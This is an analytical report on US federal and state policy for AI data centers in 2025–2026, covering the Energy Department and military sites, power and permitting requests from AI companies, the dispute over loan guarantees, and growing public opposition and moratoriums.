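Paducah and Portsmouth are former uranium enrichment plants, which used enormous amounts of electricity. *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*, an article from the news outlet NOTUS, explains that such sites often still have heavy transmission lines, that past contamination makes environmental objections less likely, and that developers can avoid local zoning disputes there.

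The Portsmouth project is twice the size of the data center OpenAI described in 2024. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans to build 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of them gas-fired, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). On August 17, 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The rest of the power would presumably go to cooling and other needs. The lease runs for 20 years according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, but 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

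Only the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the project's capacity, can run largely on electrical equipment from the old enrichment plant. The rest needs new power plants and about 50 miles of very high-voltage line, and construction would continue through 2032.

Portsmouth is also the best available test of the fast-track process. The Permitting Council accepted it in June 2026 as its first project in the advanced computing category, and key federal reviews were scheduled to finish in late December. Six months would be quick, but the project also needs separate approvals from Ohio. Data Center Frontier reports that the state's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. The state's Power Siting Board must also approve the transmission line and the first gas plant, which would generate about 2 gigawatts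 and open in late 2028 at the earliest.

The federal land may not have helped much with permits. The project's page on the Permitting Council's website describes about 1,300 acres of private land next to the department's site, with the Army Corps of Engineers as the lead agency. A developer with a big enough project on private land elsewhere could ask for the same treatment.

**Paducah** is further behind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), published on July 29, describes 2 gigawatts of new gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The plants could send the regional grid any power they produce beyond what the data center uses. Kentucky's utility regulators still had to approve the contract for electric service.

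Federal officials expected Paducah to cost more than $100 billion and create 600 permanent jobs. In 2024 OpenAI had promised 4,000 permanent jobs for an investment of the same size, or 800 per gigawatt. Paducah would have about 330 per gigawatt and Portsmouth 250.

Amentum, a government contractor, won only the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, described about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, first from gas and later from nuclear power (2026).

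The other two sites produced less. The department had identified about 44,000 acres in Idaho, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, and Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* lists December 19, 2025, as the expected decision date. Companies did submit proposals for Oak Ridge, but a department spokesman told the local outlet Hellbender Press that the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. He gave no other reason, though size may have been one. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) describes two parcels of 95 and 150 acres, and OpenAI had told the department that it needed at least 300 buildable acres per site.

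### Military bases and public land

On October 15, 2025, the Air Force offered to lease land at five bases for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Projects had to be worth more than $500 million and use at least 100 megawatts, nearly the same thresholds as in Trump's order. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* put the total at about 3,100 acres.

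Demand was uneven, and companies that had shown interest in Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee decided not to bid by the May 29 deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. In April, the U.S. Space Force (2026) announced that the Air Force was also considering three installations in Alaska.

The Army moved faster, choosing two companies in March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle will negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Both choices are conditional, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The companies pay for everything, and the Army receives part of the computing power for weapons systems and military planning. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Fort Bliss should be at least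 partly running by fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and Dugway two years later.

In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. This time it asked mainly for electricity. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army would accept a power plant on its own, but that any data center had to come with one. If the grid failed, a leased site would have to restore power within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days. The Army appears to want AI companies to pay for backup power that its bases need anyway. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027.

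On ordinary public land, the Bureau of Land Management has approved one AI data center, Townsite, near Boulder City, Nevada. It would use 167 megawatts on 88.5 acres, according to *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), an article by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the policy. The bureau's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites Trump's order to support the approval.

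Developers can use federal land to get around a local refusal, as the Townsite project shows. Boulder City had already rejected the data center, which would draw on the existing electricity supply instead of adding new plants, according to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*. *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026) reported that the bureau held no public comment period. The bureau approved the project quickly, but environmental groups and residents then took legal action. NOTUS notes that public land requires a right-of-way, a process that gives opponents more chances to stop a project than an Energy Department lease does.

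Portsmouth, Paducah, Savannah River and Townsite would have about 13 gigawatts of data-center capacity, three-quarters of it at Portsmouth. Apparently none of the federal sites had a new AI data center running by early December 2026. Portsmouth and Paducah can no longer meet the Energy Department's original goal of opening by the end of 2027. If Altman was right that AGI would arrive before January 2029, companies would have to build it almost entirely on private land.

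### Reactors

On May 23, 2025, two months before the Action Plan, Trump signed four orders on nuclear power, three of which mention AI. He cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" in Executive Order 14302, on rebuilding the nuclear industry. In Executive Order 14299, on reactors for national security, he told the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites as critical defense facilities. He also set the department a goal of having an advanced reactor operating at one of its sites within 30 months, or by November 2027. NNSA cites this order as one basis for the Savannah River project.

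In Executive Order 14300, Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. He described AI as one of several energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. He aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Power plants due in 2050 would come two decades too late for anyone planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, but they make sense if electricity use is expected to grow substantially across the economy.

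### Keeping old power plants open

The administration could add power sooner by stopping old plants from closing. The section of the Federal Power Act that allows emergency grid connections also lets the energy secretary order a plant to keep running for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep open the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which their owners had planned to close at the end of that month. He renewed both orders later that year.

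Wright justified the first Campbell order by the risk of power shortages in the Midwest that summer, an ordinary concern about reliability. The connection to AI comes from longer-term forecasts of demand. In an April 2025 order on the grid, Trump attributed a surge in demand to AI data centers and new factories. He told the Energy Department to develop a method for identifying plants critical to the grid.

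The department published its results that July. It assumed that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030 and that owners would close 104 gigawatts of plants, and it warned that the risk of blackouts could increase 100-fold. The 50 gigawatts is similar to Anthropic's request, but it covers all data centers and a longer period. The warning depends as much on the closures as on the new demand, and owners can postpone closures if they expect more demand.

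Michigan's attorney general challenged the Campbell order in court in 2025, arguing that no emergency existed. The dispute is partly about timing, because the law is meant for sudden jumps in demand and immediate shortages, while a forecast for 2030 leaves several years to build replacements. If the forecast is wrong and the data centers never open, customers still have to pay to keep an old coal plant running.

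### Requests and actions compared

The table below compares the main requests AI companies made between March and July 2025 with the Action Plan's infrastructure chapter and Executive Order 14318. "No" means neither document contains the measure. Officials did not publish an explanation for the omissions.

| Request | Who asked | What the government did | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers and power plants | Anthropic | Told three departments to offer sites | Yes |
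| Categorical exclusions from NEPA | OpenAI, Anthropic | Told agencies to share old exclusions and create new ones | Yes |
| One general environmental study to reuse at each site | Anthropic | Ordered one for endangered species only | In part |
| Nationwide wetlands permit for data centers | Microsoft | Ordered a review of whether one was needed | In part |
| Loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases | OpenAI | Ordered a support program but set no amount | In part |
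| Faster grid connections | Anthropic | Recommended them for dispatchable power plants | In part |
| Faster permits for solar and wind farms | OpenAI | Left both off the list of power sources, but a secretary can add a project | In part |
| First claim on turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act | OpenAI | Nothing | No |
| Federal approval of transmission routes in place of the states | Anthropic | Nothing | No |
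| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic | Nothing | No |

In 2026, FERC issued a rule on connecting large customers, and Congress passed the permitting law.

Federal officials gave these reasons in the two documents and in the announcements for two of the sites:

| Text | AGI | China | Growing electricity demand | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, infrastructure chapter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
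| Executive Order 14318 | No | No | No | No |
| Paducah announcement | No | Only an unnamed rival in "the AI race" | No | Yes |
| Savannah River announcement | No | Only an unnamed rival in "the global AI race" | No | Yes |

In the executive order, Trump appealed to national security, prosperity and scientific leadership, goals that would justify nearly any industrial policy. By the summer of 2026, his officials were presenting data centers on federal land as a way to lower electricity bills.

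When a federal action matches a company's earlier request, the company got what it wanted, but the match doesn't prove that the request caused the action. Biden had offered federal land in January 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their advice, and agencies had used categorical exclusions for decades. Statements of support, like those The American Presidency Project collected when the plan came out, don't prove influence either, because companies also praise policies they had no part in. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, for example, called the plan "quite strong."

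The absence of AGI from the orders is also weak evidence that officials doubted the forecasts. Lawyers write executive orders to survive in court, and a disputed forecast would give opponents something to attack. An official who believed Altman could still have cited prosperity instead of AGI.

What the government granted is more informative. Trump had promised to cut environmental reviews and expand fossil fuels well before the companies wrote to him. He readily granted the requests that fit those promises but did little for wind, solar or new federal powers over transmission. He also added coal equipment, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had prioritized. If the AGI forecasts had been driving the policy, he would have had good reason to favor the power sources that companies could build fastest, including solar with batteries.

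Direct influence would be easier to detect if an unusual detail appeared first in a company's request and then in a federal document. The closest example is the wetlands permit. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained to the Senate about wetlands permits in May 2025, and 11 weeks later both the plan and the order took up the idea of a nationwide permit for data centers. But the delay he described could hold up any large building project, whether or not AGI was near.

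## Autumn 2025: the case shifts from AGI to competition with China over electricity

In autumn 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to set a target of 100 gigawatts of new American generating capacity every year. It justified the request mainly by citing the number of power plants China was building, and hardly mentioned AGI.

### September: a blueprint, an essay and a note to staff

In September OpenAI updated its 2024 infrastructure proposals. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) opens with the claim that China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. That is more than eight gigawatts a week, and a third of total US capacity. China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none. OpenAI called the difference between the two countries the "electron gap."

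OpenAI repeated several requests from March and also offered to reduce its data centers' power use when the grid was under strain. It wanted regulators to give faster grid connections to data centers that did this.

The term "AGI" does not appear in the blueprint. OpenAI usually describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but here it replaced "AGI" with "AI," using the phrase "as AI advances."

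On September 23, Altman showed reporters around the Stargate site in Abilene and published an essay, *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to create a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, though getting there would take years. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, about equal to the generating capacity that OpenAI said the United States added in 2024. He justified the goal by citing growing demand and what AI might do, suggesting that with 10 gigawatts it might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. He did not explain why either would take 10 gigawatts, and he did not mention AGI.

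Altman was more explicit with his employees. In an internal note that day, which the journalist Alex Heath first reported, he set a goal of 250 gigawatts for OpenAI by 2033. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as wanting to deliver computing "as fast as physics allows, to power us through ASI." ASI, or artificial superintelligence, would surpass people in every field. Altman wrote that OpenAI had started 2025 with about 0.23 gigawatts and would end it with more than 2. The company later told investors it had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

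To go from 2 gigawatts to 250 in eight years, OpenAI would have to grow its capacity by 83% a year. Gardizy (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* that OpenAI had contracts for around 8 gigawatts by 2028. After that, it would have to add almost a gigawatt a week for five years. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost $12.5 trillion. Running nonstop, that capacity would use about 2,190 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of what the United States consumed in 2024, although OpenAI would build some of it in other countries.

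Gardizy considered the goal plainly aspirational. In a column republished by the Taipei Times (2025), Bloomberg's Liam Denning called it infeasible to build enough gas plants and other on-demand generation in under a decade. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2025) that a year and a half earlier companies had been talking about 5 gigawatts, and that they were now talking about 10, 15 or even 17.

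Altman also wrote to his staff, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies," which Gardizy took to mean Google and Meta. OpenAI's blueprint for the government instead described competition with China. OpenAI may well have been competing with all of them, but Washington has little reason to help one American company compete against another.

### The October 27 letter

The White House science office had asked which federal rules were holding AI back. In OpenAI's 11-page reply, Lehane (2025) proposed the target of 100 gigawatts a year. He used the words "artificial general intelligence" twice, at the end of his cover letter and in a description of the company on the last page. Both uses were part of OpenAI's mission statement, and neither supported a request. He gave no date for AGI and did not mention superintelligence. OpenAI's public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity*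 (2025), does not mention AGI.

Lehane gave these reasons instead:

- China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it had added 429 gigawatts of capacity while the United States added 51.
- The first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years, according to an internal OpenAI analysis.
- OpenAI's own plans for the next five years would need the equivalent of 20% of the country's existing workers in skilled trades such as specialized electrical work.
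- The United States could build more of its own chips, turbines and transformers.
- Electricity would become cheaper and more reliable for everyone.

Much of the extra growth could simply be the construction spending itself, since a trillion dollars is about 3% of a year's American economic output. If AI projects need as many electricians as the skilled trades figure suggests and the country does not train more, utilities and homebuilders will have fewer.

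Lehane wrote that 100 gigawatts a year would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and supply AI, but he did not say how much each would take. Stargate's six announced sites came to nearly 7 gigawatts over three years, a little over 2% of the 300 gigawatts the country would add in that time if it met the target.

The table shows how OpenAI's figures changed. The figures are not directly comparable because some cover one site or company and others cover the whole country.

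| Date | Where | Power | What the figure covers | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Document for Biden's officials | 5 gigawatts | One data center | No date |
| November 2024 | Letter to the Commerce Department | Possibly 100 gigawatts by 2030 | Apparently AI in general | "Economically transformative" models |
| March 2025 | Letter to the White House | No figure | | The industry "approaches" it |
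| May 2025 | Altman's Senate testimony | No figure | | Expected during Trump's term |
| September 2025 | *Electrons Are Destiny* | No target | | Not mentioned |
| September 2025 | *Abundant Intelligence* | 1 gigawatt a week | New AI infrastructure | Not mentioned |
| September 2025 | Altman's note to staff | 250 gigawatts by 2033 | OpenAI | Superintelligence |
| October 2025 | Letter to the White House | 100 gigawatts a year | All new US capacity | In the mission statement only |

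OpenAI had already based its case mostly on jobs and competition with China in 2024, so the shift was a matter of degree. In the spring of 2025 its executives still told officials that AGI was close, but in the autumn they left this out of their written requests.

### What OpenAI's executives said elsewhere

AI executives still expected AGI. Soon after OpenAI signed a chip deal with AMD in early October, Altman told the investment firm a16z that "we're here to build AGI," and that research therefore usually got chips ahead of products. He expected AI to make important scientific discoveries within two years. The interviewer Ben Horowitz asked whether OpenAI would build on such a scale if today's model were all it would ever have. "No, definitely not," Altman replied in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He added that OpenAI would still expand, though less aggressively,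 because it could not meet existing demand.

On October 17, ten days before the letter, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman for the best argument that AI was not a bubble. Altman said the most interesting one was that nobody knew how far intelligence could go beyond the human level, or what such intelligence could do. In the same interview, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he predicted that AI would mostly run one of OpenAI's divisions within "some small single-digit number of years."

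Other executives also connected the data centers to AGI. When OpenAI hired Sachin Katti from the chipmaker Intel in November, OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that Katti would build the computing infrastructure to "power our AGI research." Katti called it "the compute infrastructure for AGI," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps Intel’s Sachin Katti to Build Compute Backbone for AGI*.

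The difference has ordinary explanations. The White House had asked about regulations, not AGI, and officials can check how many power plants China builds more easily than they can check an AGI forecast. The argument about competition with China also holds if AGI comes late. Still, Altman's answer to Horowitz shows that the size of OpenAI's plans depended on much better models. Lehane did not tell the White House this, although a government deciding whether to lend money for the plans would want to know.

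### How much the electron gap means

One of OpenAI's figures is wrong. Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth in 2024 and that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%." The 12% is American additions as a percentage of China's 429 GW, not of global growth. The American share of global growth would have been under 11% even if no other country had built anything. In its public summary, OpenAI correctly described 51 GW as about one-eighth of China's increase.

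A more serious problem, which also affects Anthropic's July comparison with China, is that solar and wind plants rarely run at full power. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power:

*energy per year = capacity × capacity factor × 8,760 hours*

With typical American capacity factors, one gigawatt produces very different amounts of energy depending on the source:

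| Source | Capacity factor | Terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Over 90% | 8 |
| Efficient gas plant | About 60% | 5 |
| Wind | About a third | 3 |
| Solar | About a quarter | 2 |

About 277 of China's 429 gigawatts were solar and 79 were wind. At the rates in the table, and assuming 50% for everything else, the 429 gigawatts would produce about 130 on average. The true average was probably closer to 100, because Chinese solar and wind farms run at lower rates than American ones.

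This narrows the gap in gigawatts but doesn't change the ratio much, because most of the American additions were also solar, wind and batteries, and batteries only store energy that other plants produce. China probably still added about eight times as much.

China also generates its electricity mainly for industry. It produces more than twice as much as the United States. Its data centers use only about 1% of that, less in total than American data centers use, so building far more power plants than a rival does not guarantee having more computing.

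OpenAI could reply that a data center needs only enough spare power in the right place, not most of a country's new power. A utility with spare generation and grid capacity at peak demand can connect a gigawatt-scale customer without waiting to build more. Fifty gigawatts for AI would take about an eighth of the capacity China added in 2024, but nearly all of what the United States added. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, but China also added roughly 50 gigawatts of coal and gas plants that year, about as much as all US additions combined.

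This is a good argument for having spare capacity, which probably lets Chinese developers connect to the grid faster. That advantage matters less if they can't get enough advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. Plentiful power can make up for part of the shortage, because a company can run more chips that are less efficient, but it first has to buy or make them.

The argument also doesn't support adding 100 gigawatts a year. A developer in Virginia gains nothing from a new solar farm in Nevada if no line connects them. Lehane also asked for FERC to speed up connections for data centers that cut their use at peak times, which would require fewer new plants. He welcomed an Energy Department proposal for standard federal rules on large loads.

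### Tax credits, loans and guarantees

Lehane's most expensive request was to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in 2022 for chip factories, to AI data centers, AI servers, transformers, and the special steel in transformers. The credit lets companies subtract 35% of qualifying costs from their taxes, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), and Congress would have to approve the extension. If all costs qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion for a one-gigawatt data center costing $50 billion, and $175 billion for all of Stargate.

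He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially in markets that China was distorting, such as copper, aluminum and electrical steel. He asked the government to set up a reserve of these and other materials, modeled on its petroleum reserve.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender takes less risk, so it charges less interest and may lend more. Suppose a company borrows $40 billion and a guarantee lowers its interest rate from 9% to 6%. The company saves $1.2 billion a year, but taxpayers could lose billions if it fails. A guarantee may cost the government nothing for years and then a great deal at once, whereas a tax credit costs it money even if the project succeeds.

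OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* had asked the government to expand loan guarantees to help AI companies as well as manufacturers. The guarantees would help AI companies buy American-made chips "at scale," and the paper listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. The request drew little attention until November.

### The November dispute over a backstop

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government backstop could lower the cost of financing and let companies borrow more relative to their own investment. When the *Journal* asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she replied, "Exactly." Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that she withdrew the remark by the end of the day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point."

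The next day, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in response that "there will be no federal bailout for AI," according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout*. He said the administration did want to make permitting and power generation easier without raising households' electricity rates. Unnamed officials then told Bloomberg that the administration was not considering a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)). The administration's position was in line with the July order.

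Altman also responded on November 6, writing on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reported his explanation that OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories and had not formally applied for any. He wrote that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on and the economy would be fine. According to SpaceDaily, he suggested that governments could instead build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits.

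Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had published in September. A guarantee that helps an AI company buy chips is not literally a guarantee for a data center, but chips are the largest part of a data center's cost. Friar's original remarks were closer to the blueprint than Altman's correction was. Altman also repeated his request for the tax credit the day after rejecting guarantees, according to DZRH News' *OpenAI’s Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025).

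Critics worried about the amounts involved. Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025 and hundreds of billions by 2030. Revenue could grow that much only if the models improved a great deal or far more people paid for them. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1.4 trillion would buy about 28 gigawatts, a ninth of Altman's goal for 2033.

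Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House on November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that OpenAI was tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that Washington would have to rescue it. She correctly said that OpenAI had asked for the tax credit to cover data centers. She also said that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act for guarantees that could prop up its data centers. This was less precise, because Lehane's October letter had proposed that money for manufacturers, though OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper equipment. In January 2026 she put similar questions to Altman, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

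Altman had already predicted a form of government rescue in his interview with Cowen. He said that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort," as in past financial crises, and that he expected this to happen with AI. He was answering a question about insurance, not requesting a rescue. But lenders who share his expectation may already charge OpenAI less interest than its risks would justify, even without a formal guarantee.

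In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared the idea to government support for 19th-century railroads. The government took on much of the risk of building the railroads while the owners kept the profits, and Congress later had to regulate how the railroads treated customers. Wheeler concluded that public support should come with rules on fair access from the start.

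By June 2026, Sacks had left his post and was arguing against government stakes in AI companies, while Trump had hinted that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

OpenAI also changed its tone. In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), Friar wrote that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure" but to add capacity in line with credible demand. She set no target in gigawatts and again mentioned artificial general intelligence only as part of the company's mission.

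## 2026: public opposition, and AGI warnings used to argue for stopping construction

States, counties and cities decide where most data centers go, and in 2026 their voters turned against data centers. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42% in 2025.

### How opinion moved

Embold Research ran the surveys for Heatmap Pro, the news outlet's research service, and asked voters whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2026, it texted registered voters, and 2,045 responded online. Three-quarters were opposed, and more than six in ten were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The 71% comes from October, when Embold surveyed more than 2,500 people. Meyer (2026)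 noted in *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* that support had risen for the first time in over a year.

Other pollsters mostly found less opposition, but those that had asked the question before also found a steep rise. The Gallup result below comes from Fortune (2026), and the CNBC result comes from Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The rest are from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* and Politico's *Poll* (2026).

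| Poll | Date | Where the data center would be | Opposed | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | October 2026 | Near home | 71% | 42% in August 2025 |
| Gallup | May 2026 | In the local area | 71% | – |
| CNBC | October 2026 | Nearby | 63% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Near home | 61% | 49% four months earlier |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | In the local area | 57% | – |
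| Politico | October 2026 | Within three miles | 50% | 28% in January |

Politico's totals are lower partly because many of its respondents took no side. In its July poll, 41% were opposed, 24% were in favor, and about a third were neither.

Data centers draw more opposition than other kinds of construction that people often object to near their homes. In an August survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, more people favored than opposed new housing, highways, solar farms and wind farms. Data centers were the only projects in the survey that more people opposed than favored, 46% to 26%, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026).

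Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans know that they live near a data center. Most respondents were therefore judging data centers based on the news, campaign ads or other towns' disputes, so their views may keep changing.

### Local fights and the November elections

In May, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, near Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium on data centers after hours of hostile testimony. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that several developers had approached the county within weeks, and that officials feared for its water supply and quality of life. The same month, people protested at the Utah Capitol against Stratos, a proposed 40,000-acre data center project that might use 9 gigawatts.

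In Independence, Missouri, the city council voted 5–4 to approve a data center and tax rebates for the company Nebius. Two of the five supporters then lost their primaries. In a September recall election, 68% of voters chose to remove a third supporter.

Counts of local restrictions on data centers depend on the definition. NationofChange reported in August that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned them. In July, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) cited at least 54 local moratoriums, which are a narrower category. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reported that public opposition had stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. At OpenAI's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that is only about 2 gigawatts, or more if the total excludes the cost of chips.

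By autumn, data centers were a standard subject of attack ads. Politico counted 579 ads about them in competitive races for Congress and governor. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Some Republicans broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause on construction.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to pause all data center projects, won the governorship. AI and data center stocks fell sharply. The data company Cleanview estimated that her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned development, depending on how she carries it out.

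It is less clear that data centers decided the elections. Data Center Dynamics' *NBC exit poll* reported that 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (Holzman, 2026) concluded that data centers probably did not change many votes. Both can be true, because someone who already planned to vote Democratic could still call data centers a major factor. Politico's October poll supports Holzman's doubts, since 46% of respondents did not know where their House candidate stood on the issue.

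### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause of its kind. The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). This is narrower than a ban on construction. The 50-megawatt threshold is half the one in Trump's July 2025 order to speed up permitting.

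The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It leaves out:

- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research
- projects whose state applications were complete before July 14
- permits from local governments, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead

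State legislators had gone further on June 4, when they passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had not signed that bill when she issued her order. One of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act.

Developers and residents soon disagreed about what the order would stop. TeraWulf wants to build a data center of 300 or 400 megawatts at a closed coal plant on Cayuga Lake in Lansing. Its chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, told the Rochester Beacon that the order did not change the company's expectations for a project that would take years anyway (*Data center opponents see executive order as partial win*, 2026). Allison DeSario, an opponent, replied that the company had no permits, only a favorable zoning decision.

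Langlais may be right if the state finishes its study before TeraWulf needs its permits. But she also said the company was considering generating power on site, and a large gas plant would normally need a state air permit.

In Orangetown, north of New York City, DataBank said the order did not apply because the two phases of its data center would together use less than 50 megawatts. The town's planning board slowed the project instead, voting unanimously for a deeper environmental review, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

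Hochul gave utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents as her reasons. She did not distinguish between data centers that train advanced AI and those that stream films. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connection requests from data centers in the state as of May, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025.

### Other states

Texas matters more to the AI companies, since the 88.4 gigawatts planned there is more than seven times New York's total. In August, before the election, Hinojosa's Republican opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already told the state's utility regulators and grid operator to stop approving new data center connections until they had audited the pending requests. Fortune reported that this stalled about 1,800 projects.

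Serious developers can accept an audit more easily than a moratorium, because clearing out speculative requests could shorten the wait for the others. Hinojosa wanted a halt until the legislature adopted statewide rules. In Fox 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* (2026), she complained that the companies were "guzzling up all our water" and electricity while Texans had no say.

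Oregon Governor Tina Kotek paused state permits for data centers. Umatilla, a town that depends on data centers, has more than 20 projects running or in development. In October its council declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue it could lose and threatened legal action. City staff said the budget reserves were healthy but that the pause could complicate a bond for a new police station, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

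Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois suspended the state's tax incentives for data centers from July 1 but left permits alone, the Miami Herald reported. Virginia, the industry's main location, was less restrictive. Its legislators passed bills in the spring on siting and water-use disclosure, which an industry spokesman considered acceptable.

### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used AI executives' predictions as a reason to stop building data centers. In December 2025, he called for a national moratorium on them, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so. He cited AI's unregulated growth and its effects on jobs and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*).

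He introduced a bill on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version. In the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders lists statements by the people building AI:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.
- Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months."
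- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution, and ten times faster.
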